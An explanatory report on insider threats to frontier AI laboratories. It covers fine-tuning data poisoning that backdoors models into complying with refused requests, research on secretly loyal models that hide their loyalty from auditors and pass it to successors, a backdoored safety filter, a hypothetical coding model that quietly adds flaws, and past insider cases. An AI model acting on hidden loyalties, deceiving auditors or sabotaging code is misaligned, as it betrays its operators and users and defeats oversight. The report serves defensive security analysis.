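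In a less publicised part of the study, which is closer to what an insider might do, Souly and colleagues corrupted the data used to fine-tune two existing models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (the version with 8 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This time the backdoor made the models comply with dangerous requests that they would otherwise refuse. The number of corrupted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data for Llama a hundredfold. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, but fine-tuning remains a normal part of development. The researchers add that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though nobody has studied closely how practical this would be.

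Anthropic argues that its findings help defenders more than attackers. It says an attacker's main difficulty was always getting documents into the training data, and knowing how many are needed does not solve that. This is less reassuring about an employee whose job is to prepare the data than about outsiders. Anthropic also argues that the attacker has to choose the corrupted samples before the defender examines the dataset and the finished model, and this still applies to insiders. The people most likely to notice an attack are the engineers who check where data came from, the colleagues who review changes to it, and the teams that test the model afterwards.

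Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt this sort of attack. They give terrorist organisations a similar rating, but expect them to be limited to crude methods such as planting bad text in public datasets. They do not rate an extremist employee separately. Such a person would have a terrorist's motive but would not be limited to the crude methods that make terrorists less likely to succeed.

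### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor usually makes a model do one thing in response to one trigger. Some researchers worry about more ambitious tampering that would make a model secretly loyal to someone. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a government, a company executive or anyone else with enough power over the model's training.

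Loyalties can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action in fixed circumstances, much as a model with a backdoor does. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself how best to help its principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into versions of Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable model. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

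It is unclear whether anyone can build a broad loyalty into a model with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models up to early 2026 lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme on someone else's behalf. The May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* set out three conditions for a catastrophe: the attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it.

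According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met. Its assessment of concealment is the least certain, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and can keep it from communicating privately. The third condition was still unmet, but the essay predicted that this would change once models could do AI research by themselves, since a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to the next generation without further help from the attacker. Every leading laboratory is trying to automate that research, and the essay predicts that hidden loyalties will become a serious risk within a few years.

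Even then, a lone employee would find this difficult, because the loyalty would have to survive all later training. In the essay's view, most individual researchers could not manage this without help from an advanced AI system, and asking for that help would leave a written record that the laboratory could find. The essay presents senior executives and states as a greater concern because they have wider access or more resources. A violent extremist is more likely to be a junior employee than a chief executive, if only because there are many more junior employees.

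Extremists would complicate one of the essay's more hopeful arguments, that auditors could test a model for loyalty to each plausible principal in turn because the list is short. The essay counts about 25 high-priority people, plus another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training systems. But an extremist might want a model to serve a cause, such as the collapse of industrial society, rather than a person, and tests built around named individuals could miss this. Auditors could also test for loyalty to known extremist causes, but only those they thought to include.

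An extremist employee could also tamper with the systems meant to catch misuse. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which a few dozen corrupted examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The filter otherwise worked almost as well as before, so routine attempts to break it might not have exposed the backdoor. An employee who did this would make misuse easier for every outside accomplice who knew the trigger, without touching the main model.

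### How many people could do each, and could the laboratory undo it?

Delaney and colleagues want laboratories to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, in a confidential annex that malicious insiders could not read. Without these counts, outsiders can only make a rough comparison.

| Harm | People with the needed access | Can the laboratory undo it? |
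|---|---|---|
| Using an internal model | Potentially most technical staff, but fewer for helpful-only versions | It can close the account, but cannot take back the answers or reverse an attack |
| Copying the weights | Probably the fewest, if the laboratory restricts the files well | No, although a stolen model loses its lead as public ones improve |
| Taking research methods | Probably the most, since people can learn some methods by listening | No, although methods also go out of date |
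| Tampering | Staff and contractors who handle training data, code or instructions | Often, if someone finds the change and a clean copy exists |

The estimate of 500 to 2,000 technical insiders roughly indicates how many people could tamper with models, but it is one essay's guess and covers several laboratories. The number who could copy weights depends heavily on company policy. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted that number in the low tens, which suggests it was higher at the time.

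Tampering seems to be the most reversible harm, but only if someone discovers it early. The laboratory can then restore an earlier version of the model or train it again. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds subtle flaws to its work for nine months before anyone notices. Restoring that model would be easier than dealing with the code it had written in the meantime, all of which its customers would have to distrust. If the model had also helped to train its successors, the laboratory would have to check those too.

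For an extremist who wants mass casualties, misusing an internal model is probably the most practical of the four. Many employees may already have access, it doesn't require stealing large files, and the useful result might be a few pages of text. Closing the account afterwards would not recover those pages. Extremists who want to stop AI have more reason to try sabotage, and a laboratory with good backups has a much better chance of recovering from that.

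## What do earlier cases of extremists in sensitive technical jobs show?

Extremists have worked at nuclear power plants and at an airline, and followers of a violent cult have written software for the Japanese army. Most did no known damage through their jobs. Police made most of the discoveries, in some cases years after the person had left the job.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo recruited its weapons scientists away from other institutions. Seiichi Endo, whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists as the cult's top biologist, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University. Its leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had studied at the University of Tsukuba. Both did their weapons work in the cult's own buildings. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructed the programme using long interviews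 with members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The chemists made a nerve agent, but the biological programme failed.

Employers' checks could not apply to people who had already left, but the police had more evidence to work with. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced murder, kidnapping and burglary by members back almost to the cult's legal registration. Investigating those crimes earlier is the control most likely to have stopped the subway attack. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* mentions that the cult also tried repeatedly, without success, to hire Russian nuclear scientists. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw explains that Aum gave up on nuclear weapons because they were too difficult and sarin was easier (Crenshaw (2017), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*). A group that followed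 Aum's example today would try to hire a researcher away from an AI laboratory, and the laboratory's managers would know only that the researcher had resigned.

Aum used an insider at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's main defence contractors. In December 1994 a follower who worked for the company reportedly helped other members, some with military backgrounds, enter its Hiroshima research site at night to look for data on weapons technology. He had already passed whatever checks the company made. The burglary became known only when police investigated the cult after the subway attack three months later. Stricter limits on visitors and after-hours access would probably have helped more than another background check, since membership of a registered religion was lawful.

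The case closest to an AI laboratory's situation began after the attack, when Aum was already notorious in Japan. Followers ran a group of five software firms, which won their first known contracts in 1996. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) reports that their customers included Honda, the telephone company NTT and the Defence Agency, and that none had complained about the work before police exposed the connection to Aum in early 2000. Police first put the number of customers at more than 90, but by April it had reached 190 ministries and companies, according to press reports collected by CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions. According to one of those reports, a member was believed to have helped develop the Japanese navy's command and control system.

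Most of these customers had never knowingly hired the cult. A ministry would give a contract to an established company, which passed part of the work to a smaller firm, so the ministry did not deal directly with the people writing the code. The Cult Education Institute's *Japan Cult Used Software to Tap Police* reports that one Aum company supplied about 50 organisations as a subcontractor, and that computer experts thought the customers could hardly have known. The Tokyo police were one of these customers. The cult earned two million yen from that contract and gained access to classified information, according to The Irish Times' *Cult had access to police secrets*.

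It is less clear what the cult wanted from the work. The Japan Times' *Agencies examine software supplied by Aum-linked firms* (2000) reported that the army postponed a new communications system after learning that its firewall had been penetrable during development. Developers sometimes leave such openings for testing, and no attack through any of the firms' software is publicly known. Money is a simpler explanation. The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo goes into business* later described a Justice Ministry report which concluded that the cult ran its businesses, including software companies, to increase its income. Some followers also took jobs at outside companies and gave the cult part of their pay. Even so, a group that had committed mass murder had spent four years in a position to tamper with military software. The customers could have prevented this by requiring main contractors to name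 everyone who worked on sensitive code, and by having someone independent review that code before using it.

### Rajib Karim at British Airways

Rajib Karim moved from Bangladesh to Britain in 2006 and joined British Airways in Newcastle in 2007 as an IT trainee. Prosecutors said he already supported violent jihad by then and hid it from his colleagues. It is less clear whether he took the job to infiltrate the airline, because he may simply have needed work.

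An airline's checks on a new arrival's identity, right to work and criminal record reveal little about what the person believes. By early 2010 Karim was exchanging encrypted messages with Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen. Karim suggested disrupting the airline's computers, but Awlaki was more interested in getting a bomb or a person onto a flight to the United States, and Karim tried to become cabin crew during a strike. Detectives arrested him that February, before any attack. In 2011 a London jury convicted him of preparing acts of terrorism, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

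City Security Magazine's *Infiltration insiders and terrorism* compares Karim to the Irish republicans who used inside positions to choose and murder targets. He resembled them more in intent than in opportunity. He had technical access, but his contact wanted access to aircraft, which a computing trainee in Newcastle did not have. A police investigation stopped him, and it is doubtful that the airline would have noticed by itself. The airline could still have limited the harm by checking staff again before they moved into more sensitive jobs and by requiring a second person to approve changes to important systems.

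### Nuclear workers in the United States and Belgium

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. He had passed the background checks then required and could move around the plants without an escort but could not enter the vital areas. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, use his case to warn nuclear managers. Citing a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, they write that Mobley called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out "if a holy war comes".

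The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of Mobley's fellow union members did. He later went to Yemen, where the authorities arrested him in March 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He shot a guard while trying to escape. There is no sign that he damaged any of the plants. A report from a colleague was the control most likely to have worked, provided the next plant to employ him also learned of it. The limit on where he could go would at least have made an attack harder.

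In a similar case in Belgium, Ilyass Boughalab worked as a contractor's technician at the Doel nuclear plant near Antwerp from 2009, after passing a security check, and had access to restricted areas. In late 2012 he left to fight in Syria, where he reportedly died in 2014. As far as is publicly known, he did nothing to the plant. He passed the check about three years before he left, so a later check or an alert supervisor would have had a better chance of detecting his radicalization than the first one.

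Accounts of Boughalab's case often conflate it with sabotage at the same plant. In August 2014, nearly two years after he left, someone damaged the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor, causing economic losses of about $200 million. Investigators suspected an insider but had not identified the person five years later, according to Banerjee (2019), in *Book Review of "Insider Threats" by Matthew Bunn and Scott D. Sagan*. An aggrieved employee is at least as plausible a culprit as an extremist, and because the culprit's name and motive are unknown, nobody can say which vetting measure would have stopped them. Better records of who was near the turbine, or a rule against working there alone, would have helped whatever the motive was.

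Crenshaw says that people who radicalised while working at nuclear sites left their jobs before becoming active in jihadist groups, apparently without realising that their inside knowledge might be useful to the cause. Plants can't rely on future extremists to overlook this. The Islamic State cell behind the November 2015 Paris attacks seems to have understood the value of an insider. Investigators found signs that the cell planned to kidnap a Belgian nuclear official who could help it get material for a radioactive bomb.

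### The bombing at Koeberg

Of the people in these cases, only Rodney Wilkinson is known to have carried out a destructive attack on his own workplace. He was a white South African who had worked at Koeberg, a nuclear power station then under construction near Cape Town. He took plans of the site to the African National Congress (ANC), the movement fighting apartheid, which persuaded him to go back. He got another job there through a contractor. In December 1982 he placed four bombs, including one on the steel head of a reactor vessel, and left before they exploded. The plant had no working reactor yet, nobody died, and the damage delayed its opening by about a year and a half.

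The South African government of the day called the attack terrorism, and terrorism researchers include it in their data. The ANC regarded it as armed resistance to a racist state, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later gave Wilkinson amnesty. He would count as an extremist under a definition based only on support for political violence, though he attacked when he could do expensive damage without releasing radiation. The case matters here mainly because the way he got in would have worked equally well for someone who wanted to kill people.

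Thomas Hegghammer, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, described the site's security as lax in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Al-Qaeda and the Bomb* (2014). Vetting might have caught Wilkinson, particularly when he returned, but rechecking a former worker can easily become a formality. Searches at the entrance and close supervision around the reactor would not have required anyone to guess his politics.

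### How often do insiders join intending to do harm?

CPNI's *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) examined about 120 insider cases from public and private organisations in Britain. Only 6 per cent involved infiltration. In 76 per cent, the insider acted on their own initiative after joining, and in others an outsider recruited or exploited an existing employee. Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases and ideology in 20 per cent.

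Six per cent of the study's 120 cases is about seven people. Even if the cases were a random sample of all insider acts, the true share could be anywhere between roughly 3 and 12 per cent. They were not a random sample, and they included fraud and leaks as well as sabotage. The study supports the view that most insiders turn after joining, but seven people are far too few to show how extremists in particular behave.

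In a chapter of Bunn and Sagan's *Insider Threats*, Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli distinguished four ways in which a terrorist insider threat can arise. In *insertion*, a terrorist group plants a member in a facility. In *recruitment*, it approaches someone who already works there. In *outreach*, the employee approaches the group, and in *autonomous action*, the employee radicalises and acts alone. They found that insertion and recruitment were quite rare and that most serious cases seemed to involve the other two. Koeberg, which they treat as outreach, shows that a case can change type, because Wilkinson approached the ANC himself and the ANC then sent him back in.

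Hegghammer and Dæhli also searched for what terrorists had written about nuclear sites. The main online library of jihadist ideology appeared to contain no text explicitly proposing an attack on one. A search of jihadist discussion forums, some going back to 2002, found eight messages showing some interest. Far-right militants had expressed more interest than jihadists in using nuclear insiders. The two researchers did not search the writings of other kinds of groups in the same way, so their survey offers little guidance on people who oppose technology itself.

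Their count of actual incidents from 1960 to 2013 was just as low. Crenshaw reports that they found three insider attacks, two of which, Koeberg and a 1995 Chechen plot against a Russian nuclear submarine, were potentially serious. They considered only Koeberg both confirmed and serious. Hegghammer thought there had been at most a handful of others among more than 100,000 recorded instances of terrorist activity.

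The comparison with all terrorism understates the danger, because most terrorists never go near a nuclear site. Another dataset, by Gary Ackerman and James Halverson, covers 80 intrusions and attempted intrusions at nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2015. According to Crenshaw's summary, insiders were involved in a quarter of them and in nearly half of the more threatening ones. These figures include criminals and activists as well as terrorists, which explains most of the difference. Insiders were also associated with opposition to nuclear power. That finding deserves more attention at AI laboratories than the jihadist figures, because it concerns people who objected to the industry they had entered.

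Hegghammer and Dæhli suggest that terrorists avoid insider plots because recruiting is difficult. An active group expects to be under surveillance, so planting a member or approaching a stranger is risky, and it cannot count on anyone volunteering. Nuclear sites are also few, and most are in countries with little terrorism. Much of this applies to frontier laboratories, which are fewer still. The surveillance argument is weaker for a person who belongs to no group and is unknown to the police.

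### What undetected cases do to the figures

All these counts include only cases that somebody noticed. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences discussion, Bunn says that authorities had seized stolen weapons-usable uranium or plutonium in about twenty confirmed cases, but in only a few had anyone noticed the theft before the material turned up. Bunn infers that other thefts probably went unnoticed. One of the thieves, Leonid Smirnov, worked in the accounting system of a Russian fuel plant and took amounts small enough for the system to write off as normal waste.

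Undetected cases matter most when one kind of insider is harder to catch than another. Infiltrators may well be harder to catch, because they arrive prepared to hide their purpose, while an employee who turns against the company after a quarrel has often already shown anger. If investigators detected infiltrators only a quarter as often as other insiders, a detected share of 6 per cent would mean a true share of about 20 per cent. If they detected infiltrators a tenth as often, the true share would be nearly 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratio, so these numbers only illustrate how much the British figure could change.

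Some cases are also misclassified or missing. A captured insider may deny having planned the act from the start, and applicants whom recruiters rejected never enter the data. The Doel saboteur cannot be classified. But bombings and other open attacks are hard to miss, so it is fairly safe to conclude that extremists have rarely destroyed things from inside nuclear plants. The figures are a much less reliable guide to how many have copied documents, or worked quietly for years and done nothing.

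### Contractors

Mobley, Boughalab and Wilkinson all reached nuclear plants through temporary or contract work, and Aum's programmers reached the Defence Agency as subcontractors. In the British study, however, permanent staff carried out 88 per cent of the insider acts, contractors 7 per cent and agency or temporary staff 5 per cent. These findings are compatible, because nuclear plants use many temporary workers for maintenance and would therefore have many contractors among their insiders even if contractors were no more dangerous than anyone else. The risks cannot be compared without knowing what share of the workforce was on contract in each case, which the published figures do not include.

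The stronger reason to worry about contractors is that nobody may be clearly responsible for knowing who they are. The organisation that owns the system relies on the supplier's checks, and the supplier may rely on another firm's. This problem applies almost unchanged to software companies, since the Aum firms were software companies themselves. A laboratory that buys training data or specialised code can be several contracts away from the person who produced it.

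An AI laboratory has an advantage over a power station. A power station's maintenance workers have to enter the building and stand near the equipment, but a laboratory can give a remote contractor an account that reaches only one dataset. It can also keep a complete record of each change to its code. These advantages disappear if the laboratory gives the contractor the same broad account as an employee because setting up a narrower one would take too long.

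### Radicalisation after hiring

Boughalab and Mobley are usually described as having radicalized after they started work, though the exact timing is uncertain. Both went abroad for their cause. An aspiring jihadist fighter in 2012 wanted to be in Syria, and a Belgian power plant was irrelevant to that goal. Their jobs had little to do with their cause, which may explain why neither man is known to have used his access to further it.

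A laboratory employee who came to support violence against AI companies, however, would already work at the target, and leaving would end their access to what they wanted to stop. The nuclear record therefore probably understates the danger of such employees radicalising after hiring. It is a better guide to an employee who adopts a cause unrelated to AI, such as jihadism or neo-Nazism, and whose first thought may be to join others elsewhere.

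Hegghammer thought in 2014 that online propaganda was making nuclear employees more likely to radicalise after hiring. He and Dæhli recommended that governments use sting operations to make terrorist groups suspect that any employee who contacted them was an informer. That might disrupt such contact, but it would do nothing about an employee acting alone. It could also go badly wrong if an employer tried it on its own staff.

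### Ignored warnings

Bunn and Sagan use the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, to show how badly an organisation can miss the signs. Hasan had spent years defending suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and he was about to transfer to another base, so it was easier to leave the problem to the next commander. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.

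Hasan performed very poorly, but his formal evaluations were all positive. More detailed files stayed at each base, and staff destroyed them when he moved on. One FBI-led task force had intercepted his emails to Awlaki, the preacher who later wrote to Karim, and passed the matter to another task force. Each believed the other was watching for further messages. The second task force looked only at the positive evaluations and concluded that he was doing research.

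Most of these failures could happen at a software company. Managers everywhere avoid difficult conversations, and a team that is glad to see someone leave has little reason to warn that person's next team. The security team and human resources may each know only part of what happened. Remote work gives colleagues fewer chances to notice a change in someone, although it also moves more conversation into writing.

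Bunn and Sagan cite research on sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure, which is closer to an AI laboratory's work. In 97 per cent of those cases the insider's behaviour had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand, and in 92 per cent the attack followed a bad event at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. These figures are less useful for prediction than they appear because they cover only people who committed sabotage. They cannot show how many others worried their colleagues or lost a promotion and did no harm, and there must be a great many. The findings are also better evidence about insiders with grievances than about those motivated by ideology.

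Fear of AI is common at AI laboratories, so gloomy predictions about it are a poor warning sign there. Hasan's colleagues had a clearer sign, because he justified killing. Support for violence is the warning sign that also applies at a laboratory, and employees need to know that they should report it.

### The other lessons, and where software differs

Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons from security failures in nuclear plants, armies, banks and elsewhere. Several concern overconfidence. Organisations that consider their staff an elite tend to assume that insider threats occur only at other organisations, and frontier laboratories, which hire a small number of highly selected researchers, could easily make this mistake. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In 1984, a few months after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, two of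 her Sikh bodyguards assassinated her. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she had refused.

Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons. Their example is uncomfortable, though, because the security officials proposed to judge guards by their religion. A laboratory that copied them would treat many loyal people unfairly and still miss any extremist outside the suspected group. Limiting what any single guard or engineer can do avoids that problem.

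Other cases show the danger of relying on any one measure. Background checks miss people, and even a loyal employee may be coerced. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 robbers seized members of both managers' families and took £26 million. In one database of crimes at guarded facilities, about 10 per cent involved several insiders conspiring. People also stop following rules that get in their way. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off alarms, but the guards had grown used to false ones and did not check. A laboratory's security team could similarly stop reading automatic alerts if nearly all of them were harmless.

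Insiders also learn how the defences work. The FBI analyst Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. At a software company, the people who run the logging and monitoring systems are best able to do something similar, and Bunn and Sagan would review them especially closely. They also warn employers that people without plainly malicious aims can do terrible things. Their main example is Bruce Ivins, the government scientist believed to have posted the 2001 anthrax letters to draw attention to the danger of anthrax.

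The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest for theft. The uranium Smirnov stole left a gap in the stock, although the accounts were too imprecise to show it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a laboratory can't discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing and has to detect the copying itself. Once the copy has left the laboratory, it is much like stolen uranium, which Bunn and Sagan say "could be anywhere".

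Backups make sabotage easier to undo at a laboratory than it was at Koeberg. Bunn and Sagan's last lesson is to prepare for prevention to fail. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japanese officials discouraged one prefecture from rehearsing a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake because it might worry residents, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. A laboratory could rehearse its response to losing its weights or discovering a backdoor, including the embarrassing step of telling its customers.

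## What have insiders done at AI companies so far?

AI companies have accused employees of recording executives, copying confidential files, disrupting training runs and rewriting a chatbot's instructions. The motives established or alleged so far are money, a job with a rival, a grievance at work and helping a foreign state. No public evidence links any of these people to extremism, but their cases are relevant because an extremist in the same job would have had the same access.

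### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on or about 28 September 2026. OpenAI staff found it two days later, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

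OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan nearby on several days in September, although he was not authorized to use the room. The company then installed a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. That day he also left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found a second recording board in it with his wallet and identification, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that it had fired him and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, as quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

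The criminal complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings. Prosecutors have since alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the United States. Alfozan had a one-way ticket for 12 October, and the FBI reached him three days before that date. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and ordered him held as a flight risk.

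Five weeks later Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for the Saudi government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

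The next day, 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. They said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Alfozan had allegedly sorted AI-generated transcripts of some recordings by date and content. The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December.

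If those recordings exist, the bugging probably went unnoticed for more than two days. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could hardly have captured dozens of meetings, so some must have been recorded earlier or by other means. In October the FBI could not establish that the device had captured a conversation, because OpenAI had failed to recover or decrypt any of its files.

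Planting a recorder requires very little of an AI engineer's sensitive access. A cleaner or caterer can also enter a building and learn which rooms matter. The complaint alleges that, some weeks beforehand, Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant about meeting rooms and where the company usually met external partners. Many new employees might ask the same questions, so they would be a poor warning sign. But someone planning violence against executives or visiting officials would also want this information, and a company can restrict it without suspecting anyone.

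### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

The case against Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, has progressed much further in the courts. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account. The pages covered Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. By early 2023 he was also setting up his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

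Ding resigned from Google on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, where they found the uploads. The first dated from May 2022, so the theft had gone undiscovered for about 19 months.

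Google had an earlier chance to catch Ding. According to the indictment, the company detected a separate upload in early December 2023 and questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned less than three weeks later.

Google's security was good by ordinary standards. The US Department of Justice's original indictment lists guards, cameras, badge-controlled floors, two-factor authentication and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Some of these measures depended on colleagues taking them seriously. Surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, which made it look as if Ding was at work while he was in China. Google had recorded much of the information it needed, but nobody connected it until Ding had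 resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria, who is also due to try Alfozan, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

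Commercial ambition explains what Ding did without assuming that Beijing was involved. In both his case and Alfozan's, officials spoke of national security early on, and a judge later found insufficient evidence of work for a foreign government. An insider's nationality or contact with officials from their home country is weak evidence of whom they serve, and would be even weaker evidence of extremism.

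Ding also fits the pattern in the British study of insiders, most of whom turned against their employers after joining. A background check in 2019 would not have found his Chinese start-up because it did not exist yet.

### Xuechen Li and the rivalry between xAI and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI says he copied the files on 25 July and that it discovered this on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs. If so, detection took 17 days, far less than at Google, but these are one company's allegations against a man who was leaving for its main rival.

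xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* notes that she did not allow the company to amend its complaint again. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left xAI's separate claims against Li undecided.

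AI researchers often move between competing companies, so the last weeks before someone leaves are an obvious time to review their downloads. This would do less to catch an extremist, who may have no new job to go to and may want to stay to keep their access.

### Sabotage of training runs at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project. Rumours had already spread online that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated. It said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its main large models, and that it had dismissed the intern in August.

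According to a later internal notice reported by Chinese media, the sabotage took place in June and July 2024, and the intern acted out of anger over how the team allocated resources. The company then sued the intern in a Beijing court for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. That is much less than the rumoured loss, though damages claims do not always cover the full loss.

The ByteDance case is the closest known example of what an extremist who wanted to stop AI might attempt. An intern, probably among the people with the least authority in the company, allegedly wasted a team's computing time for weeks. Failed training runs are common, and engineers usually look for a bug before they suspect a colleague. The damage was small for a company of ByteDance's size, but an attacker with more authority could do more.

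### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI twice blamed an employee for changing the system prompt that guides Grok's answers. In February, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

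In the second incident, on 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May, directing the chatbot to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts.

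Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in presenting an embarrassing product as one person's mistake. It did not publicly identify whoever was responsible in May, so the motive is unknown. This is the one case where an ideological motive is easy to imagine, because white nationalists have long used the claim of a white genocide as propaganda. But Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, and an employee might have expected the change to please him. Neither motive would make the person an extremist in the sense used here.

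Users caught the May change within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction that altered only a few answers on one subject could have lasted much longer.

### False identities and contractors

As far as is known, all the people described so far were who they claimed to be, but some job applicants use false identities. Anthropic's filing for its share offering refers to such applicants, and the man accused of threatening its employees' children had applied under a false name. An applicant may give a false name to hide a criminal record, get round immigration rules, or hold several jobs at once.

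North Korea provides the best-documented examples. For years its government has placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under borrowed or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges and searches over a scheme in which workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. One participant allegedly gained access to export-controlled information at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A month later a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

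The Justice Department usually doesn't name the employers in these cases, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were frontier laboratories. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its chatbot, Claude, to win jobs at large American technology companies and to do work beyond their own abilities.

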